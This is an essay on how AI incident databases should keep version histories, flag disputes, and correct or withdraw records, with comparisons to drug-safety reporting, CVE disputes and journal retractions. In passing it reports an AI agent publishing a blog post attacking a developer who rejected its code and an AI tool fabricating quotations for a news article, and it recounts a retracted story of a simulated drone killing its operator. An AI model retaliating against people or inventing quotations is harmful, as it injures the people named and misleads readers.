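On November 24, the AI Incident Database's record of the break-in had a six-point chronology and 12 reports, up from eight in the September copy. This was a serious effort to keep up with a complicated story, but some of the new information had not reached the record's main fields. The incident date was still July 11, although the chronology described activity related to the attack from July 9. The list of harmed parties contained only OpenAI and Hugging Face, although two of the attached reports, from Reuters and Wired, described other victims. The 12 reports did not include the METR investigation,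 and the page did not mention the lawsuit California had filed eight days earlier.

The chronology gives the dates when things happened or were announced, but not when the editor added each of its six points. A reader therefore can't tell from the note whether AIID had the July 9 date in August or only in October.

Under AIID's guide, such notes are always optional. Atherton and McGregor say that editors need not add one just because time has passed or a later development exists, but that editors should not silently change what an incident covers. Optional notes save work on the many records where nothing happens after the first week. But a missing note could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody looked. Adding a "last checked" date would take almost no work and would let readers tell the difference. It would also have made the neglect of Incident 337 obvious.

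AIID has a public edit history, which is more than many databases provide. The page for Incident 1604, for example, has a "View History" link. An edit history is most useful if it shows the old text, the editor and the reason for each change. AIID doesn't require a note for every change, so the reasons are likely to be the weakest part of its history.

### Merges and shifting counts

AIID also keeps a page for each entity that appears in its incidents, whether a company, a group of people or an AI system. These pages often need tidying, because one incident may name "Waymo" and another "Waymo LLC". An editor can merge two entities by choosing one to keep and one to delete. AIID's software then updates every incident that mentioned the deleted entity and redirects its old page to the page of the entity that was kept.

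Atherton and McGregor warn that editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Suppose 12 incidents name a hypothetical company, Halden Robotics, and five name Halden Software, including two that name both. An editor merges the two companies' entries, and 15 incidents now name Halden Robotics. If the companies turn out to be separate, the live entries no longer show which incidents belonged to which. Someone has to reread all 15 or recover the information from an old backup.

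The merge also raises Halden Robotics' count by 25%, from 12 to 15, without any new incidents. A researcher who compared last year's total with this year's might report that the company's products had become more dangerous. Atherton and McGregor recognise the problem and advise researchers to record the date they accessed or downloaded the data.

According to their guide, editors should save the names and identifiers, and one representative incident, before an especially important merge. That helps them detect a mistake but not reverse it. It would be better to store each merge as a separate change, with a list of every incident it rewrote. Editors could then undo the merge by reversing the change to each incident on the list.

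AIR has firmer rules about identifiers. Kumar and colleagues never reuse one, and if they merge two records, the retired identifier becomes an alias of the one they keep. On the registry's public site, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Enkrypt AI promises that identifiers never change and gives a ready-made citation for each record. Kumar and colleagues froze the data for their paper on September 5, 2026. They version later updates separately and tell readers not to use them when reproducing the paper's results.

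The freeze lets anyone check the paper's figures against the data behind them, even if many records later change. However, it preserves the records only as they stood on one date. Between freezes, AIR's curators correct records "in place with provenance", which is weaker than keeping full versions unless the provenance includes the old text. The permanent links lead to an address on a hosting company's domain, so they work only as long as someone maintains that address.

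AIR makes it easier to reproduce a published statistic, while AIID has a public history link and offers downloads of its full database. AIR made its promises only a few months ago, so it has not yet had to keep them through a change of staff or a loss of funding.

### Reports that may be incomplete

Regulators have long dealt with the conflict between reporting quickly and reporting accurately. They accept an incomplete report and require the sender to update it.

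In drug safety, companies and authorities exchange case reports in E2B(R3), a format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Each case has a worldwide unique number that stays the same in every later report. Each report also gives the date the sender first heard about the case and the date of the most recent information. The format has no field for marking a report as "initial" or "follow-up", because the same report may be the first that one authority receives about a patient and the third that another receives. Recipients work out which it is from the case number and the dates.

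The format also distinguishes new information from corrections. If a company changes a report without learning anything new, for instance to fix a wrongly coded symptom, it marks the report as an amendment and gives a reason. There is no "final" report, since a doctor may always provide another test result.

Deadlines can also allow for an early notice followed by a fuller report. Under an older ICH guideline, E2A, a company that learns of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction in a clinical trial has seven days to notify regulators, then eight more to send as complete a report as possible.

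Article 73 of the EU's AI Act adopts this approach for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. If necessary, they may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

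A repository can label its own records as initial, follow-up or final, even though it can't set deadlines for the companies it writes about. Incident 337 would have become "final" with the NTSB's last report. The label would mean only that nobody expects new evidence, so editors could still change a final record if some appeared.

### Citing a database that keeps changing

People who cite the AI Incident Database (AIID) are usually citing data that keeps changing. Paeth and colleagues describe the dataset as under continual development, and the database's *Apps and Summaries* warns users not to treat it as a static data product. Data for past years changes too, because editors keep finding old incidents.

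One way to keep a history is to archive dated copies. The suggested citation for Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart based on AIID's data, gives the date of access, April 17, 2026, and points to a copy archived on March 4. Readers can therefore see the exact chart that an author used. They can't see the incidents behind it, because the numbers reached the chart through another publication, the AI Index.

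The Research Data Alliance, an international group that develops standards for sharing data, has a more thorough solution. In 2015, its working group on data citation published 14 recommendations, which can be summarized in the following steps.

1. Never overwrite a row. Mark the old one as replaced and add the new one, with the time of each change.
2. When a user selects part of the data, save the query and the time at which they ran it.
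3. Give that query a permanent identifier, which the user can cite.
4. Sort the results in a fixed order and store a checksum, a short code that changes if any of the results change.

Years later, anyone can rerun the saved query on the data as they stood when the query was saved, and compare checksums to confirm that the result is identical. A journalist could cite "incidents that named Tesla as the developer, as of August 1, 2026", and readers would always get the same list. The database needs to store every change with its time, as the second clock also requires, but it doesn't have to save a separate copy of the list for each user.

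Numbered releases are much simpler. UCDP, the Swedish project on armed conflict, published version 25.1 of its event data in 2025, and its monthly candidate releases have numbers such as 25.0.3. A paper that cites version 25.1 refers to one fixed file. The number matters even to someone studying a war from the 1990s, because the project also revises its data for earlier years.

Small projects can do this too. A database of Victorian fiction has published dated, numbered files of its authors and titles since 2018, as its *Database Snapshots* page shows. It planned to release files every June and December but has none for June 2022 or June 2023. Missing a release date is a small problem, since every published file is still available under its own number.

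The AI Incident Database (AIID) is already close to this standard. According to its instructions, developers can download a full backup and restore it on their own computers. In principle, a researcher with an old backup could rebuild the database as it was on the day the backup was made. AIID would still need to give each backup a version number and ask everyone who publishes a count to cite that number.

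### Sources that change or vanish

Even a complete history of a record is of limited use if the record's sources have changed. OpenAI published its post on July 21 and added seven points about the break-in a week later (Fortune, 2026). An editor who linked to the post on July 22 without saving a copy would now be citing text that did not exist when they wrote the record. Hugging Face left its first announcement unchanged. In late November, the page still included the sentence about not knowing which model was behind the attack, four months after OpenAI had identified the model as its own. Leaving the announcement unchanged is useful to historians but confuses readers who find the page through a search.

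News articles often change after publication. For *NewsEdits* (2022), Spangher, Ren and colleagues collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles, nearly four per article, from more than 22 English- and French-language outlets. Sentences that journalists added or deleted were more likely than unchanged ones to contain new events, main points or quotations. So the edits often affect the information an incident editor would have copied.

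Other pages disappear. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021), in *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, checked links from New York Times articles to specific pages on other sites and found that a quarter no longer worked, including 72% of those from 1998. In a sample of the links that still worked, 13% led to pages whose content had changed significantly.

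If pages disappear at a steady rate and 38% are gone after ten years, about 21% are gone after five. A record with a single source then has about a one in five chance of losing its only evidence within five years. For a record with nine sources, like Incident 337, the chance of losing at least one in that time is about 88%, if the losses are independent. The true figures may be lower, because established news sites probably keep their pages longer than the average website.

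AIID saves the text of each report and the date someone downloaded it. Atherton and McGregor call this evidence preservation and forbid editors to paraphrase or "improve" a source while cleaning up its formatting. AIID doesn't save every report in full. For a long technical reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, it reproduces only the introduction and refers readers to the original site for the findings. If that site closes, readers won't be able to check the findings from AIID's copy.

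AIR publishes only short quotations, and its curators check every week whether the sources are still available. If a source disappears, the quotation can still show what the source claimed, but not the surrounding text. For example, a reader who sees only "The agent deleted the database" can't tell whether the article went on to say that the company denied it.

Copyright is a legitimate reason not to republish whole articles, but a repository can still keep a private copy of each one and publish its checksum and the date. If the article later vanishes, a court or an auditor can ask to see the copy and confirm that nobody has altered it. Repositories can vanish too, so it also helps to send every link to a public web archive. When ProPublica, an American news organisation, stopped maintaining one of its databases, it left a partial snapshot from 2025 in its place and referred readers to the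 Internet Archive for other dates.

### Histories that contain private information

Keeping a permanent history of every record can harm the people named in it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out the name of a private person whose identity adds nothing to the incident, such as the elderly victim of a scam. If an editor deletes such a name a year later, it remains in every earlier version, every snapshot and perhaps the saved article. If the complete history is public, anyone can still find the name there.

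The repository should therefore be able to redact part of an old version. The version number, date and editor stay visible, with "personal information removed" as the reason. The repository moves the full text to restricted storage, or deletes it if the law requires. For a snapshot, it can publish a redacted replacement under a new number and take down the old file. This breaks the rule that snapshots never change, and researchers who cited the old file will no longer be able to get it. Those drawbacks are acceptable for a database of harms to people, provided that a notice explains which fields are missing, so that nobody mistakes the redaction for a change in the evidence.

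If an early version of a record wrongly blamed a company or person, they have a fair complaint when that version still turns up in search results. But deleting it would hide the repository's own mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old version readable, ask search engines not to list it, and put a banner at the top with a link to the current version.

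## Correcting, disputing and withdrawing a record

A version history shows how a record has changed, but editors still have to decide which change the evidence calls for. Deleting a record over one wrong number loses a real incident, and correcting only the numbers when the incident never happened leaves it in the counts. Scientific journals, drug regulators and the people who catalogue software flaws have all written rules for this choice, and an incident database can borrow from each.

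### Five actions, from mildest to strongest

| Action | When to take it | What readers see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a detail | One claim is wrong, and the record would still belong in the database with that claim fixed | The new text, with a dated note about the old one |
| Flag a dispute | Credible evidence contradicts a claim but does not settle it | A "disputed" mark next to the claim, with the objector's name and reasons |
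| Lower a grade | The evidence for a claim has become weaker, or better evidence points the other way | The new grade and the reason for it |
| Reclassify | The event happened, but the record is in the wrong category | The same identifier in a new category |
| Withdraw | The event never happened, or no AI system was involved | The identifier and a notice, but no entry in the counts |

Editors should take the mildest action that makes the record accurate.

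Three of these actions have equivalents in journals. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose advice many journals follow, updated its retraction guidelines in September 2025. It also published separate guidance on the "expression of concern", a notice that warns readers about a possible problem before it is resolved. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes when each notice applies. A correction is for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions. A retraction requires clear evidence, for example that the findings are unreliable or that the authors committed misconduct. An expression of concern is for significant and credible worries when the evidence is inconclusive. COPE's previous *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) advised against retracting a paper if its main findings were still reliable and a correction could deal with the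 errors.

Lowering a record's grade is useful for an incident database because nobody has to object first. If the only witness to an event takes back part of a statement, the editor can lower the grade the same day. Journals have no equivalent step because they don't grade their papers.

A dispute flag should require a denial backed by evidence, such as logs, a recording or a named witness. Companies deny most allegations against them, so if every denial produced a flag, most records that involve a lawsuit would have one and readers would learn to ignore it. The database should still include a denial without evidence as the company's response.

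Kumar and colleagues reclassified two of their AIR records after finding that they were borderline cases without AI in the relevant role. They kept both identifiers and tagged the records "not_ai" instead of hiding them, so anyone who cited one can still find it.

Drug regulators distinguish between withdrawing a case and changing it. In E2B(R3), the format for exchanging reports of side effects, a sender can mark an earlier report as amended or as nullified. Nullification voids the whole case, for instance because it never happened or duplicates another one. Under European guidance, a company should nullify a case if the reaction turns out to have begun before the patient took the drug. If the doctor only stops believing that the drug caused the reaction, the company should send an update and keep the case. By the same rule, an AI incident database would withdraw a record if no AI system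 was involved, but would usually give it a lower grade if the AI system probably didn't cause the harm.

Strong evidence against causation can make a record fail AIID's but-for test. But editors should be slow to withdraw a record for this reason, because causes are harder to establish than facts, and a causation grade of "contradicted" already shows readers that the evidence is against causation.

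Repositories also change their own rules, and a record is not a mistake just because it does not fit a new definition. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main catalogue of software flaws, forbid applying rule changes to existing records. An incident database could instead move such records into a category called "outside current scope". It should keep them separate from withdrawn records so that a change of definition does not look like a large number of false reports.

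### How the software world handles disputes

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives a number to each publicly known security flaw in software. MITRE, an American non-profit, plays a central role in running it, and nearly 500 organisations can assign numbers, many of them for their own products. A published record can get a "disputed" tag, which leaves it in force, or it can move to a "rejected" state, which means nobody should use it any more. The "disputed" tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

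A case from 2023 shows how the two differ. In July 2019, someone told the developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, that it mishandled extremely long delays between retries. The developers decided that this was a bug with no effect on security and fixed it two days later. On August 22, 2023, an anonymous person had the bug published as a security flaw, CVE-2020-19909. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, under a policy of assuming the worst when information was missing.

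The developers heard about the record on August 25 and asked MITRE to reject it. MITRE refused. In a reply reprinted in curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), MITRE wrote that there were "multiple perspectives" on whether the record was useful, and that the bug was a real weakness that could cause retries far more often than the user had asked for. MITRE flagged the record as disputed and added a note with the opposing view. The change log on *CVE-2020-19909* shows the word "disputed" in the description from August 28. On September 5 the National Vulnerability Database lowered the record's score to 3.3.

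The curl developers still consider the whole record bogus, and they have a good argument. To trigger the bug, a user has to request an absurdly long delay, and nobody has shown that an attacker could gain anything from it. But both sides agreed that the bug existed, and on what it did and when it was fixed. They disagreed about whether to call it a security flaw. A flag and a lower score suit that kind of disagreement because readers can judge for themselves from the agreed facts. If the bug had never existed, rejecting the record would have been the only accurate response.

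MITRE handled the note less well. An early version attributed the objection to "some third parties" without saying that they included the software's developers. A dispute flag should name the objector, because "OpenAI disputes this" and "a commenter disputes this" deserve different weight.

Disputes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), the security researcher Tod Beardsley counted them in the CVE programme's public files in early January 2026.

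| Year in the CVE number | Records | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Share of these disputes that ended in rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 44% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 13% |

The last column is probably too high, because it leaves out disputes where the tag was dropped and the record was kept. Beardsley doesn't explain why 2024 was so different. In the other two years, a disputed record usually stayed disputed. He considers several reasons for the low numbers, including that objecting may be so much trouble that few people bother.

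VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, flags an entry when someone raises a reasonable objection and publishes the objector's reasoning. If the entry is entirely wrong, VulDB revokes it and rejects the CVE number. An AI incident database could adopt this policy almost unchanged.

### Removing a record without a notice

If new evidence undermines a core premise of a record, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to stop adding material or revise the record to show the uncertainty. They warn against keeping a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If the evidence no longer supports an AI system's involvement, editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

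The rule is sound except that it doesn't require a public notice after a removal. The guide asks editors to correct errors transparently and to explain changes to an incident's boundary in an editor's note, but that note is part of the record, so removing the record can remove the explanation too. Duplicates are handled better, because their retired numbers redirect to the surviving record.

If a record is removed without a notice, someone who follows a citation to it can't tell whether the story was false, the editors made a mistake or a company's lawyers complained. A volunteer who later comes across the original headline could also resubmit a false story in good faith. AIID's editors may then accept it, because they check whether an event is new by searching the existing incidents, and that search won't find the removed record.

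Silently removing a mistaken record also harms the company or person it accused. The best remedy for a mistaken public accusation is a public statement that it was wrong. Without one, copies of the accusation remain elsewhere online, and the accused has no page to cite showing that it was withdrawn as wrong.

NISO, an American standards body, sets out the journals' solution in its recommended practice *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). It treats removing a paper's text as an extreme step, which may be justified by a court order, a danger to someone's privacy, legal rights or health, or missing licences. Even then, the publisher keeps a "tombstone" page with the title, the authors and a public notice that explains the removal. In all other cases the retracted paper stays readable, with "RETRACTED:" in front of its title. The colon distinguishes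 the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "Retracted".

CVE and E2B(R3) offer weaker versions of the same protection. A CVE number survives rejection, and ManKier's *cve-reject*, a manual page for one of the programme's tools, says that a published record can be rejected only if a replacement record is supplied. The manual's example includes a reason for the rejection. But rejection deletes the original description from the live record, so Beardsley had to search the programme's file history to count the published records that had been rejected. Under E2B(R3), a nullified drug report keeps its case number, and European guidance says it stays in the database for auditors but is excluded from scientific analysis.

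The best approach for an incident database is to keep a withdrawn record's number, notice and old text, but exclude the record from the counts. The old text belongs in the version history, linked directly from the notice. Editors can restrict access to it for the same reasons that NISO accepts for removing a paper.

### Three stories that fell apart

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy missile sites and killed its human operator when the operator refused to approve some of the strikes. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a summary, and newspapers around the world reported the story in early June. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and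 that the story was a thought experiment.

An editor who had recorded this story should have flagged it after the Air Force's denial and withdrawn it after Hamilton's statement. The denial alone would not have justified withdrawal, since a military might well deny an embarrassing test. Hamilton was the story's only source, and once he took it back, no evidence remained. He may have been under pressure from his employer, but that suspicion is not evidence that the simulation took place.

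The record should not be reclassified as a hazard, because AIID's guide excludes thought experiments. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and he may be right, but the record would show only that someone had imagined a danger. An editor following the current guide would not have admitted the original story as an incident either, since a drone that "kills" someone in a simulation harms nobody.

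In the Swedish case from Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster blamed human error for the deletion of a television season. The loss may be real and only the claim about AI wrong. If no agent took part, the editor should withdraw the record from an AI database and state in the notice that the deletion itself is not in question.

Before withdrawing a record over "human error", an editor should find out what the human did. A technician may have deleted the files by hand, or an agent may have deleted them because a technician gave it the wrong folder. In the second case an AI system was involved, so the editor should keep the record, correct the description and lower the grade for the claim that the agent's own mistake caused the loss.

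How much to trust a finding also depends on who investigated. The broadcaster examined its own failure, but it blamed its own staff, which reflected badly on it, so its conclusion deserves more trust than if it had blamed an outside supplier.

Withdrawals like this should be uncommon. Wang and colleagues found that for every record in conflict with its source, 38 only needed a detail corrected. If AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents had the same error rates, about 480 would need a correction and about 13 might need to be withdrawn. That is a big assumption, because most of AIID's incidents don't involve agents.

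**The retracted article.** In February 2026, an AI agent attacked the developer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post after he rejected its code. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about this and took it down the same day, after Shambaugh pointed out that it attributed quotations to him that he had never said or written. The site's editor-in-chief acknowledged in an editor's note that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, called this a serious failure of the site's standards and apologised to Shambaugh.

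The evidence for the attack did not depend on the retracted Ars Technica article. Shambaugh had described the attack on his own blog before the article appeared, and the rejected code and the agent's post were both public. Someone who saw only the word "retracted" might wrongly conclude that the attack never happened.

The editor of an incident record should therefore leave the incident in place, label the article as retracted in the record's list of reports, and check each claim for which the article was the only source. The editor must also remove any quotations taken from the article. If the editor had counted it as an independent source for a claim, that claim's grade may need to be lowered. COPE's 2025 guidelines take a similar approach to reviews that combine many studies. According to Science Editor, a journal should retract such a review if its conclusions rely on work that has been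 corrected or retracted, but can keep a review that only mentions such work.

The retraction also points to a possible second incident, in which an AI tool attributed invented words to a real person and a news site published them. This could have its own record because it is a specific event with a named victim, and the publisher has admitted it. Under AIID's guide, the two would be separate but related incidents, since they differ in system, mechanism and harm.

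A bad source can affect many records at once. In AIR, a single website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records of generative AI agents that acted themselves. Nothing suggests that this site is unreliable, but if a source of that size proved to be, the editors would have to review dozens of records. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that, for large groups of fraudulent papers, COPE now recommends stating in each notice that the paper belongs to an affected group and giving authors who had no part in the fraud a chance to have their papers reviewed again. Editors of incident databases could likewise look for a second source before they withdraw any record in an affected group.

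### Who can ask for a change

Anyone should be able to ask for a record to be corrected or withdrawn. Those who know most about an incident, such as the company that built the system or the person it harmed, often have the strongest interest in it, so excluding them would exclude much of the evidence. According to MITRE, both suppliers and third parties can dispute a published record in the CVE programme. The 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* requires every organisation that assigns CVE numbers to offer a public way to start and escalate a dispute.

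A request should identify the disputed claim, explain what is wrong with it, include or link to the evidence, and disclose any interest in the outcome. Editors can then judge the evidence without guessing at the requester's motive. A reader who finds an error deserves credit, and COPE's new guidelines allow journals to name such people in the notice with their consent.

**Deadlines.** COPE wants retraction notices published "as soon as possible" once an editor is convinced that a retraction is needed, and it lists reasons that don't justify delay, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished university investigation. It sets no fixed deadline because cases vary too much, its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch. Andrew Grey, a researcher in New Zealand whose work has led to many retractions, called the advice too vague. He argued that notices, which can currently take many months,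 should appear within a few weeks of the decision.

Grey has the better case for incident databases. Chescheir is right that nobody can predict how long an investigation will take, but a repository can still promise how quickly it will respond. The following deadlines would be realistic for a small team:

- Three working days to acknowledge a request and log it.
- Seven days to flag the record, if the request includes credible evidence against a claim.
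- Thirty days to decide, or to publish what the editors are waiting for and when they will look again.

MITRE flagged the curl record within three days of the developers learning it existed, so a week to flag a record seems reasonable. COPE similarly recommends an expression of concern if resolving a credible problem will take several months.

The workload should be manageable. By Beardsley's count, about one in 300 CVE records for 2025 was disputed. At that rate, AIID's whole collection would have five or six disputes. Companies accused of hurting people have more reason to object than companies with a software bug, so planning for 50 would be safer.

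**Right of reply.** NISO recommends making reasonable efforts to show authors a retraction notice before it appears. An incident editor could likewise show a notice to the companies and people named in the record and give them a week to point out factual errors, but should not let them veto it. Their reply should appear under their name, next to the record and separate from the editors' summary. Harmed people need the same opportunity, because a correction that favours a company may contradict what they experienced.

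**Conflicts of interest.** COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) leave the final decision to the journal's editor and give publishers a supporting role, partly to limit the influence of business interests. They make an exception when the editor has a conflict of interest.

AIR has a conflict of this kind. Kumar and colleagues disclose, to their credit, that their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it could benefit if agents appear dangerous. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze their data in September 2026. Until it is, a company that wants to challenge a record has to ask people whose employer may profit from that record. A company that lost such a challenge would have reason to doubt the result, even if they decided it fairly.

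In the CVE programme, many software makers assign numbers to flaws in their own products, and they may prefer not to admit a flaw. Alec Summers, an engineer at MITRE, told CyberScoop that an outside researcher can then use the dispute policy and its escalation process. Small repositories have no higher level to escalate to. AIID has two incident editors, who also wrote its guide, so an appeal would go back to the people who made the decision. Repositories could instead hear each other's appeals, which would take few extra resources. AIID's editors could review contested AIR records, and AIR's curators could review contested AIID records.

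**Companies facing lawsuits.** A company in court has an obvious reason to want a record softened, because journalists and opposing lawyers may quote it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is one case in which every word about what the company knew could matter. Plaintiffs have the reverse incentive and may want "allegedly" deleted. Editors can protect themselves by deciding in advance what each legal event does to a grade:

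| Legal event | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The company denies the claim in court | None on the grade. Add the denial as a response. |
| The parties settle without an admission | None. The conduct remains alleged. |
| A judge dismisses the case on procedural grounds | None on the grade. Note the dismissal. |
| A court makes a finding of fact | Regrade the claim to match the finding. |
| A company's lawyer threatens to sue the repository | None, unless the letter contains evidence. Log the request. |

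The second row follows AIID's existing guide. The last row is the hardest to follow, because a non-profit with a few staff may not be able to afford a lawsuit, even one it would win. Publishing a log of who requested each change and what the editors did would at least let outsiders see whether requests from lawyers succeed more often than requests from readers.

The law sometimes limits what a repository can say. NISO warns that a journal may not be free to give its reason for a retraction, and that people may take a missing reason to mean there was no serious problem. If editors can't explain a withdrawal, the notice should therefore state that they can't.

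### What makes people let go of a false claim

People can keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that the fire had started in a closet containing cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction stating that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire.

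Two reviews give very different estimates of how much a false claim still misleads people after it is corrected. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples totaling 6,878 participants. Its effects are in standard deviations, where 1 is a large difference between two groups. Corrections reduced belief in the false claim by 1.14 to 1.33, but an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who had read both the claim and the correction was still more misled than 77% to 86% of people who had never seen the claim.

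Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05 remaining after correction. This is about 0.1 standard deviations, which means the average corrected reader would believe the claim more strongly than just 54% of people who never saw it. The two reviews selected different experiments, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Both found that corrections help and that some influence remains, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much.

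For a person writing a notice, the results on what makes corrections work are more useful.

Most importantly, a correction should explain what really happened. Readers in Johnson and Seifert's study relied much less on the paint and gas to explain the fire when they were also given evidence of arson. Telling readers only that the closet was empty leaves the fire unexplained, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. A notice for the Swedish case should therefore say that the human error was the cause, as well as that no AI agent was involved.

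General warnings do little to stop people relying on false claims. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned some participants that the media don't always check facts before publishing, and gave others a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. The detailed warning reduced people's reliance on the false claim more than the general one did, but didn't eliminate it. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone. These results give reason to doubt that a disclaimer at the bottom of a website protects its readers. The word "reportedly" may also do little, although the experiment didn't test it.

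A notice can safely repeat the false claim. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that corrections worked better when they explicitly restated the claim, although some earlier advice was to avoid this for fear of making the claim more familiar. Experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) suggest that it matters little whether the truth comes before or after the claim.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when they were delayed, when people had heard the claim several times, and when the claim had come from a credible source. Corrections were more effective when they came from the source of the original claim. A notice about the drone story should therefore quote Hamilton's retraction before the Air Force's denial, even though the denial came first.

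In the review by Chan and colleagues, more detailed corrections were associated with stronger debunking but, oddly, also with more lasting belief in the false claim. It seems best to explain the correction and leave out other detail.

Most of these experiments used short invented stories and tested people soon afterwards, so the effects could be smaller for someone who read about a real crash two years ago.

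### A notice for Incident 337

AIID's record of the crash in Spring, Texas, makes a good test because the NTSB provided a full alternative explanation. An editor should first check the agency's investigation files for whether cruise control was on, since the only account that it was off is second-hand. If the files confirm that account, no AI system was involved, and the record should be withdrawn with a notice like this:

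> **WITHDRAWN: Incident 337, fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, April 17, 2021.** A drunk driver caused this crash by speeding, and no automated driving or cruise control system was in use. This record used to state that the car was reportedly on adaptive cruise control. That was wrong, and was based on what Tesla said in April 2021, before investigators had finished examining the car's data. Police first believed that nobody was driving because they found the driver's seat empty, but security cameras had filmed the owner getting into that seat, and he apparently moved to the back after the crash. Nobody disputes that two men died, but the editors withdrew the record because it does not describe an AI incident. It no longer appears in any count. The evidence is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report of February 8, 2023, and investigation files. [Editor] withdrew the record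 on [date] at the request of [name, or "a reader"]. Earlier versions are at [link], and readers can challenge this decision at [link].

The first paragraph gives the true cause, and the second repeats the false claim once. The third explains why the mistake was believable, so that a reader who remembers the empty seat can trust both that memory and the notice. The notice omits the driver's name because readers don't need it to understand the correction.

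The same notice should appear at the top of the page at the record's old address, and the title should begin with "WITHDRAWN:" wherever the site displays it, including in search results and ready-made citations. NISO recommends both measures for retracted papers.

A dispute flag can be much shorter. For the invented electricity company Norvale Power, whose AI agent wrongly cut off hundreds of homes, an editor could have written this after the company blamed its contractor:

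> **Disputed:** Norvale says a faulty list from a contractor caused the disconnections, but it has not published the list. The energy regulator is investigating. The editors will review this claim when the regulator reports, or by July 1 at the latest.

The review date keeps the editors from forgetting the flag. If the regulator has published nothing by July, they can set a new date or close the question as unresolved. NISO likewise allows an expression of concern to stay in place permanently if the problem can't be settled but isn't serious enough for a retraction.

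## Passing corrections on to those who reused the record

A notice at the top of Incident 337 would reach everyone who opens the page, but not the people who rely on a chart, news story or label made from a copy of the database.

### How far a record travels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's incidents by type of harm and severity. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME magazine, used the results. It said that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, and that AIID had more incidents for the first ten months of 2025 than for all of 2024. It also said that the MIT researchers had not yet fully validated the tool, and that Atherton attributed part of the rise to closer media attention. A reader who remembers only the eightfold figure can't tell which incidents it includes, and so can't tell whether a correction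 to one incident affects it.

Some publications reuse AIID's records indirectly. Stanford University's yearly AI Index publishes a count based on AIID's data, and Our World in Data charts that count. McGregor adds that The Guardian relied on AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale".

Researchers also combine repositories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pools 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM to study how companies, courts and others respond to incidents. It uses one media article for each entry and extracts the responses with a language model. This is a practical way to handle thousands of incidents, but it misses anything reported after the article was written. All nine of AIID's reports on the Spring crash date from 2021, so if the pooled data include that record, they lack the NTSB's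 final findings. The same event may also appear in two or three of the repositories, and correcting one record doesn't correct the others.

### When the error is already inside an analysis

The best evidence on how a bad record affects later work comes from medicine. Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, and on meta-analyses, which combine the studies' results into one estimate. If a journal later retracts one of those studies, the combined estimate still includes its results.

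In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how retracted trials had affected meta-analyses, as part of a project called VITALITY. They searched 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one of them in a meta-analysis. They then repeated the calculations, first with the original data to check that they got the published answer, and again without the retracted trials. They were able to do this for 3,902 meta-analyses.

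| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A change of direction means that a treatment that had seemed better than the alternative now seems worse, or the reverse. About 85% of the affected meta-analyses contained just one retracted trial. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with ten studies as for those with 20 or more.

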